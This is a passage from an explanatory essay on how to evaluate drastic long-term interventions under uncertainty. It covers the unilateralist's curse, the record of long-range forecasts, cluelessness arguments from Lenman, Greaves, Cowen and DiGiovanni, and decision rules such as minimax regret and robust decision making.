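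The shape of the prior also matters. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a true value above +6 has about a one-in-a-billion chance, so the formula attributes a reading of +6 almost entirely to error. But perhaps most interventions achieve little and a few achieve an enormous amount. If one in ten came from a much wider curve, with a standard deviation of 10, the same reading would support an estimate of about +1.3. Advocates can argue that their proposal is one of these exceptions, but they need evidence other than the high estimate itself.

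### Asking who else could act

A careful government may correctly estimate that an action would do harm, but the action may happen anyway because another government made a larger error. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and could each take the action alone. If each member acts on their own judgement, somebody takes the action more often than is best.

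Suppose the true value of releasing a cooling aerosol into the upper atmosphere is −0.5, and five countries judge it independently with an error of 1. Each has a 31% chance of thinking it would do good. The chance that all five see it as harmful is 0.69⁵, or about 16%, so the chance that at least one thinks it worth doing is about 84%. With ten countries, that chance is nearly 98%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem to the winner's curse at auctions, where the bidder who most overrates an item tends to win it and pay too much.

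Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which discourages members of such a group from acting alone. Members could pool their information and reasons, allow for the curse in their own calculations, or defer to what the group would decide. The table shows how rules like these would perform in the example, and how they would perform if the true value were +0.5 instead.

| Rule for the five countries | Harmful action goes ahead | Beneficial action goes ahead |
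|---|---|---|
| Any country may act if its own estimate is above 0 | 84% | 99.7% |
| Any country may act, but only if its own estimate is above +1 | 29% | 84% |
| A majority must have estimates above 0 | 17% | 83% |
| The average of the five estimates must be above 0 | 13% | 87% |
| All five must have estimates above 0 | 0.3% | 16% |

Averaging does best overall because it uses the most information. If one country's estimate is +1 and the other four average −0.8, the average of all five is −0.44, and the first country should hold back unless it knows something the others don't. If all five relied on the same flawed study, their errors would be similar, so the curse would be weaker, but averaging would also correct much less.

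The last row covers interventions that need everyone's consent. A single state can start a preventive war or release an aerosol, so the danger is that the state most optimistic about the outcome will act. A worldwide ban may need every major power to agree, in which case the most pessimistic one decides. If five governments each had a veto, they would block a beneficial ban 84% of the time.

The principle has a mixed record. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, quotes Bostrom and his co-authors conceding that historical experience does not clearly support it. The people of Saint-Domingue freed themselves without waiting for other governments to agree, and a vote among the colonial powers would have gone against them. So how well the principle works depends on who belongs to the group and whether its members want what is best for everyone. The historical record also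 makes irreversible lone action look better than it is. When people can abandon failed experiments and copy successful ones, a few good initiatives can outweigh many bad ones. But people can't undo a failed preventive war, or the release of rabbits by settlers in Australia.

### Consulting the record of long-range forecasting

Shrinkage requires a figure for the error of an estimate, and the obvious source is the record of similar forecasts. Muehlhauser searched for such a record in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), because the foundation wanted to know how much it could rely on its own forecasts of ten years or more. He found that very little can be learned from past exercises. Some predictions are precise enough to check, such as one from 1980 that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, but nobody can check a 1964 prediction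 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, because the forecasters never defined "reliable". Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, and few exercises included a simple rule of thumb for comparison, so even a correct forecast may just have been an easy one. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but it had many of the same problems.

One small study, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people can forecast decades ahead. It scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change or regions would secede.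 Only some of the participants specialised in these subjects.

The researchers used Brier scores, which square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. For comparison, they scored a rule that assigns every country a probability equal to how often such events actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

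| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: true frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: true frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Nuclear specialists forecast well even 25 years ahead. On average they gave a 72% chance to the countries that became declared nuclear powers in that time and 9% to those that did not, while other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Specialists on borders had no advantage, and errors on border questions grew about two and a half times as fast with time as errors on nuclear questions.

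This is evidence against the view that nobody can foresee anything 25 years ahead, but it is limited. Tetlock and colleagues say they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Only three countries crossed the nuclear threshold (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so much of the specialists' advantage rests on three events. But participants might have done better with more time and a finer scale, since they spent only about a minute on each country and had to round small probabilities to zero or 10%.

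The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat within 25 years. Nuclear specialists put it at 11%, and the others at 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had used them in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. As with the Cold War, one peaceful outcome is weak evidence about the risk. Tetlock and colleagues note that it could have been 5% a year. For the whole century, the two groups gave nearly the same estimate, about 40%.

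The newest evidence comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people, some of them subject experts and some "superforecasters" with a record of accurate prediction, answered questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They reached it that July. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

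The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, adds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but even it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events. An evaluator can reasonably use them for parts of the baseline, but they help much less in predicting the trajectory with the intervention, since a drastic intervention is meant to break a trend. The people in these studies were also forecasting only what would happen, and the difference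 an action would make is harder to predict and much harder to check.

The correlations between accuracy on short-term questions and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. Short-term accuracy therefore doesn't yet show whose views about extinction deserve more trust, though the organisers had hoped it would. More questions will resolve in 2030. For now, an evaluator whose verdict depends on the risk of extinction this century has to run the calculation with both groups' figures, because she cannot use these results to choose between them.

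## Allowing for consequences nobody has foreseen

An evaluator can vary an estimate's inputs, shrink the estimate and average it with other people's, but the result will still cover only the consequences somebody has thought of. A fifty-year worldwide ban would also have a vast number of unforeseen effects, and over thousands of years these could easily matter more than everything in the model. Some philosophers conclude that we are clueless about which option is better overall.

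### Why unforeseen effects neither fade nor cancel

The philosopher James Lenman gave the best-known statement of this worry in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). In one of his examples, Allied commanders must choose between two French beaches for the D-Day landings. One beach would turn out far better for the future of civilisation, but they have no idea which. They know that landing at one of them will break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks this gives them at best an extremely weak reason to choose the other beach, because the dog's pain is so small compared with the effects they cannot foresee. He argues that our ignorance of distant consequences is nearly always this great, so we cannot use consequences to decide how to act.

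Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* why an action's effects don't die away over time. Suppose someone stops to help an old lady across the road. Both of them are then a few seconds late everywhere they go that day, and they slightly delay other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that night, and even a few seconds' difference almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. The couple have a different child, who does different things and has different descendants. The number of people whose existence depends on the stop grows with each generation. An action's effects can therefore cancel out in expectation while the actual differences it makes keep growing.

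Greaves uses the theory of random walks to argue that we also shouldn't assume the good and bad effects cancel. If an action has n independent effects, each equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse, their sum is seldom close to zero. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about √(2n/π), which grows with n. The table also gives the chance that an action with a foreseen benefit of 10 or 1,000 units turns out better overall.

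| Random effects (n) | Average size of their sum | Foreseen benefit of 10 | Foreseen benefit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 82% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 54% | almost 100% |
| 1 million | 798 | 50.4% | 84% |
| 100 million | 7,979 | 50.04% | 54% |

With 10,000 random effects, a foreseen benefit of 10 units is almost no guide to which action will turn out better. A benefit of 1,000 units would be just as uninformative with 100 million random effects. Greaves accepts that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one action will in fact have better consequences than another.

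### When ignorance is symmetric

Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. If we give such matching stories equal probability, they don't change the difference in expected value between the two actions. The expected benefit of acting is still 10 or 1,000 units in every row of the table. Greaves calls this situation simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

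Her reply relies on the principle of indifference, under which we give possibilities equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. If we know only that somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, we could divide the possibilities into red and not red and give a red book a probability of one half, or we could list ten colours and give it one tenth.

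The same problem affects estimates of persistence. Suppose we know only that a reform's effects will last between 100 and 10,000 years on average. If we treat every average in that range as equally likely, there is a 91% chance that it is above 1,000 years. But the same range corresponds to a chance of between 0.01% and 1% that the effects end in any given year. If we treat every value in that second range as equally likely, the chance that the average is above 1,000 years is only 9%. Indifference gives us no reason to choose one over the other.

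Greaves concedes that the unrestricted principle is false and that nobody has worked out the right restrictions. But she thinks giving up all such reasoning would be worse. People reason this way about an unfamiliar coin, and statisticians do so when they start analysing a medical trial with a "flat" prior. The stories about the old lady seem to be a clear case where the principle holds, because they differ only in which action leads to the dictator. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves cannot separate simple cases from harder ones in this way, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

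Others have answered Lenman without relying on symmetry. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we can follow them even though we can't trace the effects of any single act. A forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that invisible consequences would still matter even if nobody could track them. That point may defend consequentialism as a moral theory, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to impose a ban.

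One could also deny that the dictator would be a consequence of helping the old lady. Simon Friederich's *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (2025) links the problem to the philosophy of causation. On some accounts, one event causes another only if the connection is fairly stable, enough to survive small changes in the circumstances. The connection between helping the old lady and the dictator is extremely unstable, because if a bus had been two seconds late, helping her might have prevented the dictator instead. Hájek raises a related doubt in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. To compare an action with its alternative, we must assume that there are facts about what would have happened if we had acted otherwise, which he finds startling.

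These considerations help most with effects that depend on tiny accidents, but symmetry had already made those effects fairly harmless. A worldwide ban would also have stable effects, for example on how readily governments sign the next treaty. An evaluator needs only probabilities for what would follow from each option to calculate the ban's expected value, and she can have those even if there is no fact about exactly what would have happened.

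### Specific reasons on both sides

Greaves thinks a problem she calls complex cluelessness is more serious. It arises when we have some reasons to think one action's indirect effects would tend to be much better than another's, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Charity evaluators can estimate fairly well how many young children the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population, partly because the children later have their own and partly because parents may choose to have fewer when more of them survive. People disagree about whether the world has too many people or too few. Outside funding for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. These effects could be larger than the benefit to the children themselves,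 and nobody knows whether they are good or bad on balance.

Unlike the stories about the old lady, the arguments about population do not come in matching pairs. Arguments that the world is overpopulated concern things like resources and pollution, while arguments that it is not might concern innovation or the value of additional lives. Greaves says no plausible principle requires us to assign a claim a 50% probability whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

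The technology ban raises the same difficulty. It might teach governments to cooperate against later dangers, or it might teach them to hide their research better. Suppose the foreseen effects of the ban are worth +6 units, cooperation would add 40, and concealment would subtract 40. If p is the probability of cooperation, the expected value of the ban is

6 + 40p − 40(1 − p) = 80p − 34.

The ban is worth −2 at p = 40%, +6 at 50% and +14 at 60%, so its value is negative if p is below 42.5%. A historian who knew every arms treaty of the past century could reasonably put p above or below that threshold.

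Greaves points out that such cases are everywhere. People face them when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and most people make a judgement and live with it. She leaves open whether this means we should worry less about the effects of charity, or that she hasn't yet identified what makes the charity case so uncomfortable.

### Do drastic actions escape because their stakes are large?

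The economist Tyler Cowen thinks large foreseen effects can still guide our choices despite our ignorance of the distant future. In *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), he asks us to imagine a terrorist about to detonate a nuclear bomb in Manhattan. We should obviously stop him, even though doing so will change who is born and might lead to the birth of another Hitler, and even though the explosion might frighten governments into disarming.

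Cowen suggests that Lenman's dog seems irrelevant because a dog's leg is too small a thing to change a rough comparison. Someone who thinks Mozart and Beethoven are about equally great needn't change her mind if a scholar finds one more short piece by Beethoven, but fifty more symphonies as good as his Fifth would give her reason to. Similarly, if landing at one beach would kill a hundred civilians and the commanders know of no other difference, they should choose the other beach. Cowen concludes that we should give more weight to very large consequences and less to minor ones, a position he calls "big event consequentialism".

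He also argues that there is always some chance that the world will end soon, perhaps because of an asteroid. If it does, only the near-term effects count, so he thinks those effects should decide the matter if everything later is truly incalculable. This works if the incalculable part contributes exactly zero. In the ban example it contributes between −8 and +8, depending on a probability that nobody can determine precisely, so a small chance of an early end doesn't settle the verdict.

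Greaves mentions Cowen as someone who relies on unforeseen effects cancelling out, at least for big actions. This seems unfair, since he writes that we cannot count on most of them to cancel. Her cases of complex cluelessness give a better reason to disagree with him. They include a government's decision whether to go to war, and few decisions have larger foreseen effects. Larger actions usually have larger systematic side effects too. If we multiply every figure in the ban example by ten, the foreseen benefit rises to +60, but the total ranges from −20 to +140 as p goes from 40% to 60%, so the sign is as uncertain as before.

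Cowen's argument therefore supports preventing disasters more strongly than causing upheavals. In the Manhattan case, the likely knock-on effects, such as further attacks and wider panic, are reasons to prevent the attack, just as the deaths are. A preventive war would kill millions of people now for the sake of a later gain, so the foreseen effects count against it and the case for it rests on effects that are harder to predict. Cowen says that his view does not justify Mao's Great Leap Forward. He thinks we can be confident about some large goals, but that even our best ideas about how to reach them have only a slight chance of being right.

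### Ranges of probability

Someone who cannot choose between 40% and 60% for the chance of cooperation might instead hold an imprecise credence, which is a degree of belief represented by a range of probabilities rather than one number. Greaves suggests that complex cluelessness might consist in having a set of probability functions (complete assignments of probabilities), all equally well supported, that disagree about which action has the higher expected value. In the example, the ban is worth +14 under some functions and −2 under others.

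| Range for p | Foreseen effect | Expected value of the ban | Better than nothing on every p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45–55% | +6 | +2 to +10 | yes |
| 40–60% | +6 | −2 to +14 | no |
| 40–60% | +10 | +2 to +18 | yes |
| 30–70% | +10 | −6 to +26 | no |

A bigger foreseen benefit can still settle the question, as Cowen hoped, but only if the range is narrow enough. Greaves does not insist on this description of cluelessness. She allows that an orthodox Bayesian may be right to say that each person should settle on a single probability, by whatever means, and act on it.

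In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen draws the more troubling conclusion that we have no compelling decision theory that takes the long term into account without playing down how deep our uncertainty is. He combines imprecise credences with the maximality rule, which allows any action unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability function in the set. If the indirect effects are large and obscure enough, the functions will nearly always disagree about which action is better, and the rule will allow nearly everything. Many of the rankings of good causes that effective altruists have proposed then lose their support.

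Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees that unknown consequences are unlikely to cancel and will probably matter more than the ones we can assess. But he describes the problem as one of fragile credences, which are probabilities we expect to change a great deal if we learn or think more. For example, a month of reading might move our 50% for the ban's effect on cooperation to 30% or 70%, whereas our 50% for a fair coin will stay the same however long we think about it. On this description we still have a best guess, and its fragility is mainly a reason to do the reading before acting.

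### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

So far we could at least name the effects on each side. Unawareness means not having thought of some possible consequences at all, rather than being unsure how probable they are. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni based an argument on unawareness in a 2025 series of essays, *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance*, and restated it in 2026 as three premises. PhilEvents' *CFP*, the call for entries to an essay competition about the argument, describes it as leaving the impartial altruist "with no justified verdict on which action does more good".

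Under the normative premise, we have impartial grounds for preferring one action to another only if we in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to weigh every possible consequence for everyone, would give it the higher expected value. This expectation can be quite informal and doesn't require knowledge. But a rule of thumb that favours an action is not enough unless we have reason to think the rule tracks the action's overall consequences.

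The conceptual premise applies when we understand the consequences only very coarsely. DiGiovanni thinks we then have no reason to expect the idealised version of ourselves to rank either action higher, or to rank them as equal. On this view, the two actions are incomparable, and we should not invent a precise expected value for each or force ourselves to guess which is better.

The empirical premise is that our understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions open to us. Our actions could have consequences that we have never imagined, and others that we can describe only in outline. "A permanent world government", for instance, covers a huge number of possible societies, some wonderful and some dreadful. People also keep discovering considerations that reverse earlier verdicts, which suggests that there are more to find. In the model of the technology ban, for example, including a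 6% risk of a lasting regime turned the verdict against the ban, and then allowing for tyranny without a ban turned it back in favour.

If all three premises are true, nobody is justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds. The conclusion doesn't cover other kinds of reason, and DiGiovanni says that norms such as honesty and compassion can still guide people who have no idea how their actions will affect the world as a whole.

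### Three replies and his answers

The simplest reply is that unknown effects cancel in expectation. MacAskill has said something like this about the effects of changing who is born, and it is essentially Greaves's answer to simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni objects that not knowing which direction the unknown effects go is different from having evidence that they are symmetric. Whenever we discover a new consequence, we also learn something about those we haven't discovered, and that breaks any exact symmetry.

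It is often unclear which way the discoveries should move our estimate, even if we accept a critic's reply that we should simply update on them. Suppose researchers have found ten side effects of earlier bans, and seven were harmful. The undiscovered side effects may be mostly harmful too. Or perhaps opponents of bans looked harder for harm, in which case the undiscovered effects are more likely to be good. DiGiovanni is right that this differs from the old lady's case, where our ignorance is balanced, but the example doesn't show whether our ignorance here is bad enough to prevent any comparison.

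Another reply is that our best guesses are at least slightly better than chance. Lewis argues that because people can make difficult geopolitical forecasts successfully, we should place some trust in their guesses about which actions are better overall, which is a similar task. Michael Dickens, who entered the essay competition, adds that we are unaware of many things even when we choose a sandwich, yet nobody suspends judgement about which one to choose.

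DiGiovanni accepts that the difference between lunch and the whole future is one of degree, but thinks it is very large. We have no direct evidence that our intuitions about overall consequences track the truth. We have some evidence from short-term forecasting, but we also have reason to fear that the possibilities we think of are a biased sample. He finds it unclear how to weigh one against the other, and this matters because the long-run stakes are so large. If an action will make the future either 10,000 units better or 10,000 units worse, a guess that is right 51% of the time is worth +200 units, and one that is right 49% of the time is worth −200. We can't tell from any existing record of forecasts which of those accuracies we have at predicting the whole future. A government that started a war because of a 51% hunch would be accepting a certain, enormous harm because it trusted that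 its accuracy was 51% rather than 49%.

Defenders of precise probabilities reject the conceptual premise. They point out that we always have to choose something, and that any choice amounts to a bet. Lewis and Carl Shulman argue that people who replace numbers with ranges make worse decisions. There is also a theoretical argument that people who find some options incomparable can be exploited. Someone who can't compare A with B might swap A for B, and later swap B for a slightly worse version of A, which she also can't compare with B. Each swap seemed permissible, but together they leave her worse off.

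DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose does not give us an impartial reason to choose one option over the other, and that picking one number from many equally good ones is arbitrary. He thinks the claim that precise numbers lead to better decisions is circular, since "better" here means better on average according to some precise set of probabilities. He also finds the assumptions behind the argument about swaps less plausible than his own normative premise. His answers are persuasive about the whole future, where nobody can check which numbers worked best, but less so about shorter periods, where forecasters can compare their numbers with what happened.

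West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, another competition entry, questions whether unawareness is as strange as it sounds. West says that when a new argument changed his mind about a decision, he already had the relevant facts and had only failed to combine them. On this view, our estimates are the current results of an unfinished calculation, and learning a new argument is like getting the result of another step. This makes unawareness less mysterious, but it does not show that our current estimates are close to the final answer.

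### The August 2026 essay competition

The competition received 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, announced that Elliott Thornley had won first prize, and that Magnus Vinding and a writer using the pseudonym Impartial Partially had shared second. The judges did not award a further prize of up to $50,000, because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their view is not an independent assessment of the argument.

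Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, accepts imprecise probabilities but argues that some preferences are still justified. Suppose a strict ban is worth 100 units if inspectors can detect secret research and 0 if they can't, while open development is worth 0 if they can and 100 if they can't. A weak compromise is worth 40 either way. The probabilities we take seriously for inspectors being able to detect the research range from 10% to 90%. Neither the strict ban nor open development is better than the compromise across the whole range. But tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected value of 50 at every probability in the range, compared with 40 for the compromise. If we may prefer an option that is better on every probability we take seriously, then we can justifiably prefer the coin toss, and DiGiovanni's conclusion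 is too strong.

This is an elegant objection to the claim that no preference is ever justified, but it gives less practical help than it seems. Thornley recommends avoiding actions that are not best on any probability in the range, and choosing one that is uniquely best on at least one of them. One of the judges, Jesse Clifton, replied that such an action might be terrible on other probabilities, so being best on one is weak support for it. He also noted that once the coin has landed, we no longer prefer the option it picked to the compromise. Thornley had proposed testing for actions that are never best by comparing each action with slight variations of it, such as giving a charity one cent more or less. A commenter showed that an action can fail this test without being worse than any alternative, and Thornley agreed that the test doesn't work. The example also depends on knowing the payoffs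 of 100, 40 and nothing, which unawareness makes us doubt.

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) objects to treating preferences as all or nothing. Under the maximality rule, an action can be better on 999 probability functions out of 1,000 and still not count as preferable. As Aldred and Tremlett report, he suggests measuring the degree of preference by dividing the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the ban example, doing nothing is worth exactly 0. A ban worth between −2 and +14 has a midpoint of 6 and a half-width of 8, which gives a degree of 0.75. If the range widens to between −10 and +22, the degree falls to 0.38. A degree above 1 means that the ban is better across the whole range.

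The idea is attractive because a government with one dissenting adviser is clearly in a better position than one whose advisers are evenly split. But the judges pointed out that the ends of the ranges are vague, so the degrees will be too. The measure also uses only the ends of each range, so adding one extreme scenario could change it considerably. A commenter on Vinding's essay doubted that a set of probabilities contains any useful information beyond what all its members agree on.

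The pseudonymous essay defends a form of bracketing, which means setting aside the consequences we are clueless about and choosing on the basis of the rest. It is more a proposal for how to act if DiGiovanni's conclusion is right than an objection to his premises.

The empirical premise still looks like the most vulnerable of the three, because one justified comparison between real options would refute it. Cowen imagines a cosmic disaster that destroys 99.9999% of all intelligent life in the universe. It could in principle lead to something better, but hardly anyone would hesitate to prevent it. Our understanding of the consequences is therefore precise enough to compare the options in some imaginary cases, and DiGiovanni has to show that it is too coarse for every decision people actually face. He says that two options are incomparable when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about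 how to fill in the details, which is a reasonable criterion but doesn't obviously cover every real decision. It seems to rule out a comparison when we consider starting a preventive war for the sake of the distant future, but not when we consider stopping the bomber in Manhattan.

### What follows for a drastic intervention

If DiGiovanni's argument succeeds, nobody can justify a ban, a war or a forced change in births by its total effect on the long-run future. Nobody can justify opposing one on those grounds either, since doing nothing also has consequences that nobody has foreseen. But the argument weakens the case for a preventive war more than the case against it. Advocates need the distant benefits to outweigh millions of deaths, while opponents can still appeal to ordinary moral reasons against killing people who have done nothing to deserve it. The argument does much less damage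 to the case for a ban whose supporters mainly want to prevent accidents that would harm people now alive, because that reason doesn't depend on the distant future.

Falling back on ordinary morality may not completely avoid the problem of cluelessness. Tremlett (2026), in *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, quotes a judge who observed that any plausible moral view compares consequences somewhere, for example in requiring us to save two drowning children instead of one. Supporters of such a view need to explain why our cluelessness about what the children and their descendants will do does not also undermine that comparison.

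If the argument only partly succeeds, we can still compare some options but not others. The invented figures below show how that could affect a choice between several options. Each total is the foreseen effect plus the range of possible side effects, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| Option | Foreseen effect | Expected side effects | Total | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | +2 | −1 to +1 | +1 to +3 | better |
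| Ban, little evidence about side effects | +6 | −8 to +8 | −2 to +14 | unsettled |
| Ban, better evidence from earlier treaties | +6 | −4 to +4 | +2 to +10 | better |
| Preventive war | −20 | −60 to +60 | −80 to +40 | unsettled |

On these figures, the government has a case for licensing but not yet for the ban, even though the ban has the larger foreseen benefit. Studying how states behaved under earlier treaties might provide a case for the ban. Even then, the ranges for the ban and for licensing overlap, so the ban would be better than doing nothing but not clearly better than licensing. An advocate of the war can truthfully say that it might be worth +40, but she has no better grounds for that figure than an opponent has for −80.

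The widths of the ranges are the hardest part to estimate because they have to cover effects that nobody has listed. An evaluator can get some guidance from how much her own estimate has moved so far. If the last five considerations she added each moved it by about 10 units, a margin of 8 for everything still missing is almost certainly too small.

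## Choosing when the estimates do not settle the matter

When the ranges for two options overlap, a government still has to choose, and its choice can depend on the rule it uses. The table gives invented values for three policies on the dangerous technology. The values depend on whether delay helps, by giving people time to make the technology safer, or backfires, by driving research into hiding. As in the ban model, a normal future is worth 1 and extinction 0.

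| Option | Delay helps | Delay backfires | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Full ban | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Short renewable pause | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

### Expected value, worst cases and regret

Suppose delay helps with probability p. The expected value is then 0.88 + 0.05p for the pause, 0.80 + 0.16p for the full ban, and 0.90 for no ban, whatever p is. No ban is therefore best if p is below 40%, the pause if p is between 40% and about 73%, and the full ban if p is higher. The pause leads by at most 0.011, when p is 62.5%, so if running it reduced its value by another 0.012, it would not be the best option at any probability.

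A government that cannot agree on p could use the maximin rule and choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, which here is no ban. But maximin doesn't take probabilities into account, so a government following it would reject the full ban even if everyone were 99% sure that delay helps.

Minimax regret also works without probabilities, but it takes missed gains into account. An option's regret in a given case is how far it falls short of the best option in that case. If delay helps, the full ban is best, so the regret of having no ban is 0.96 − 0.90 = 0.06. If delay backfires, having no ban is best, and the regret of the full ban is 0.10. The pause has a regret of 0.03 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the pause.

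Adding an option that nobody wants can change this choice. Suppose an adviser proposes a crash programme to finish the technology quickly, worth 0.80 if delay helps and 0.97 if it backfires. The largest regrets become 0.07 for no ban, 0.17 for the full ban, 0.09 for the pause and 0.16 for the crash programme. The rule now ranks no ban above the pause, although neither has become better or worse.

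Adding a scenario can have the same effect. Suppose the pause might end in a sudden race between states, in which case no ban is worth 0.90, the full ban 0.92 and the pause 0.82. The pause's largest regret rises to 0.10, and the rule again favours no ban. This happens even if everyone puts the chance of such a race at one in a thousand, which would lower the pause's expected value by less than 0.0001. An advocate who chooses the scenarios can therefore strongly influence the recommendation.

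One possible fix is to measure regret between two options at a time, as a judge in the cluelessness essay competition suggests in *Results*. The pause then beats no ban whether or not the crash programme is an option, because the pause can fall short of no ban by at most 0.02, while no ban can fall short of the pause by as much as 0.03. The judge concedes that under this rule A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

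In a July 2026 interview, Ord said that a common mistake in planning for advanced AI is to minimise regret instead of maximising impact. Some people avoid five-year projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI arrived first and made the work pointless. Ord argues that if a longer project would otherwise do ten times as much good as a shorter one, it is still the better choice even if this risk halves its value.

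Ord's objection does not apply directly to the formal rule, because he is criticising a feeling and the rule measures lost value. But the rule has the same underlying fault. If p is 90%, minimax regret still picks the pause, even though the full ban is worth more (0.944 against 0.925). The rule is easier to defend when nobody can give good reasons to put p in one part of its range rather than another.

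### Testing a plan against many futures

In robust decision making, planners ask which actions today would be consistent with our long-term interests instead of what the long-term future will bring, as Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) propose in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Lempert and Popper count a plan as robust if it achieves the decision-makers' goals reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, whatever happens. They trace the method to work at RAND in the early 1990s on climate change and on the move of eastern European countries to market economies.

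Analysts list the goals, the available plans and the uncertain factors, and build one or more computer models that connect them. They then run each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without first deciding how likely each combination is. They search the results for conditions under which a plan fails, revise the plan to cope with those conditions, and run everything again. Decision-makers consider probabilities only late in the process, when they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be for them to prefer another plan.

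The ban model can show this on a small scale. Suppose the chance that states comply is 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, the chance of a lasting regime is 1%, 3% or 6%, and the regime is half as good as a normal future. The ban beats doing nothing in six of the twelve combinations. It fails whenever compliance is at 20%, and at 40% or 60% it fails if the regime is too likely. If the planners make the inspectors' powers lapse every five years, and this keeps the chance of a lasting regime at 1%, the ban succeeds in nine of the twelve combinations, failing only when compliance is at 20%. The planners might next revise the ban so that it ends if inspectors find widespread secret research. They would also have to check that weakening the inspectors' powers doesn't reduce compliance.

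In *Identifying and Evaluating Robust Adaptive Policy Responses to Climate Change* (2010), Lempert and David Groves applied the method to the long-term water supply plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in southern California. In their simulations, costs and shortages could become severe if precipitation fell sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater basin. The agency could avoid many of the high-cost outcomes by updating the plan as conditions changed. It could avoid more by also expanding groundwater storage and water recycling early, monitoring supply and demand, and investing in efficiency and storm-water capture if it foresaw shortages.

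These results come from simulated futures, so they don't show that the agency's customers ended up better off. A water agency can revise its plan every few years and learn from its neighbours, which would be much harder with a worldwide ban. The method also requires somebody to decide what counts as failure, and the runs cover only futures the modellers have imagined. Counting successes is misleading if people treat every combination as equally likely. Nine successes out of twelve, for example, would be little comfort if compliance was almost certain to be low.

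The method's main advantage is that people who disagree about probabilities can still work on the same plan. A supporter and an opponent of the ban could both accept that it fails when compliance is low, and then argue about how to detect that early. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* argues that methods which need agreed values, models and probabilities at the outset are of limited use when an organisation has none of these.

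### Permitting whatever no alternative clearly beats

The table applies the maximality rule, which permits any option that no alternative beats across the whole range of probabilities, to the three policies.

| Range for the chance that delay helps | Options the rule permits |
|---|---|
| 45–55% | pause |
| 30–60% | no ban, pause |
| 65–80% | pause, full ban |
| 30–80% | all three |

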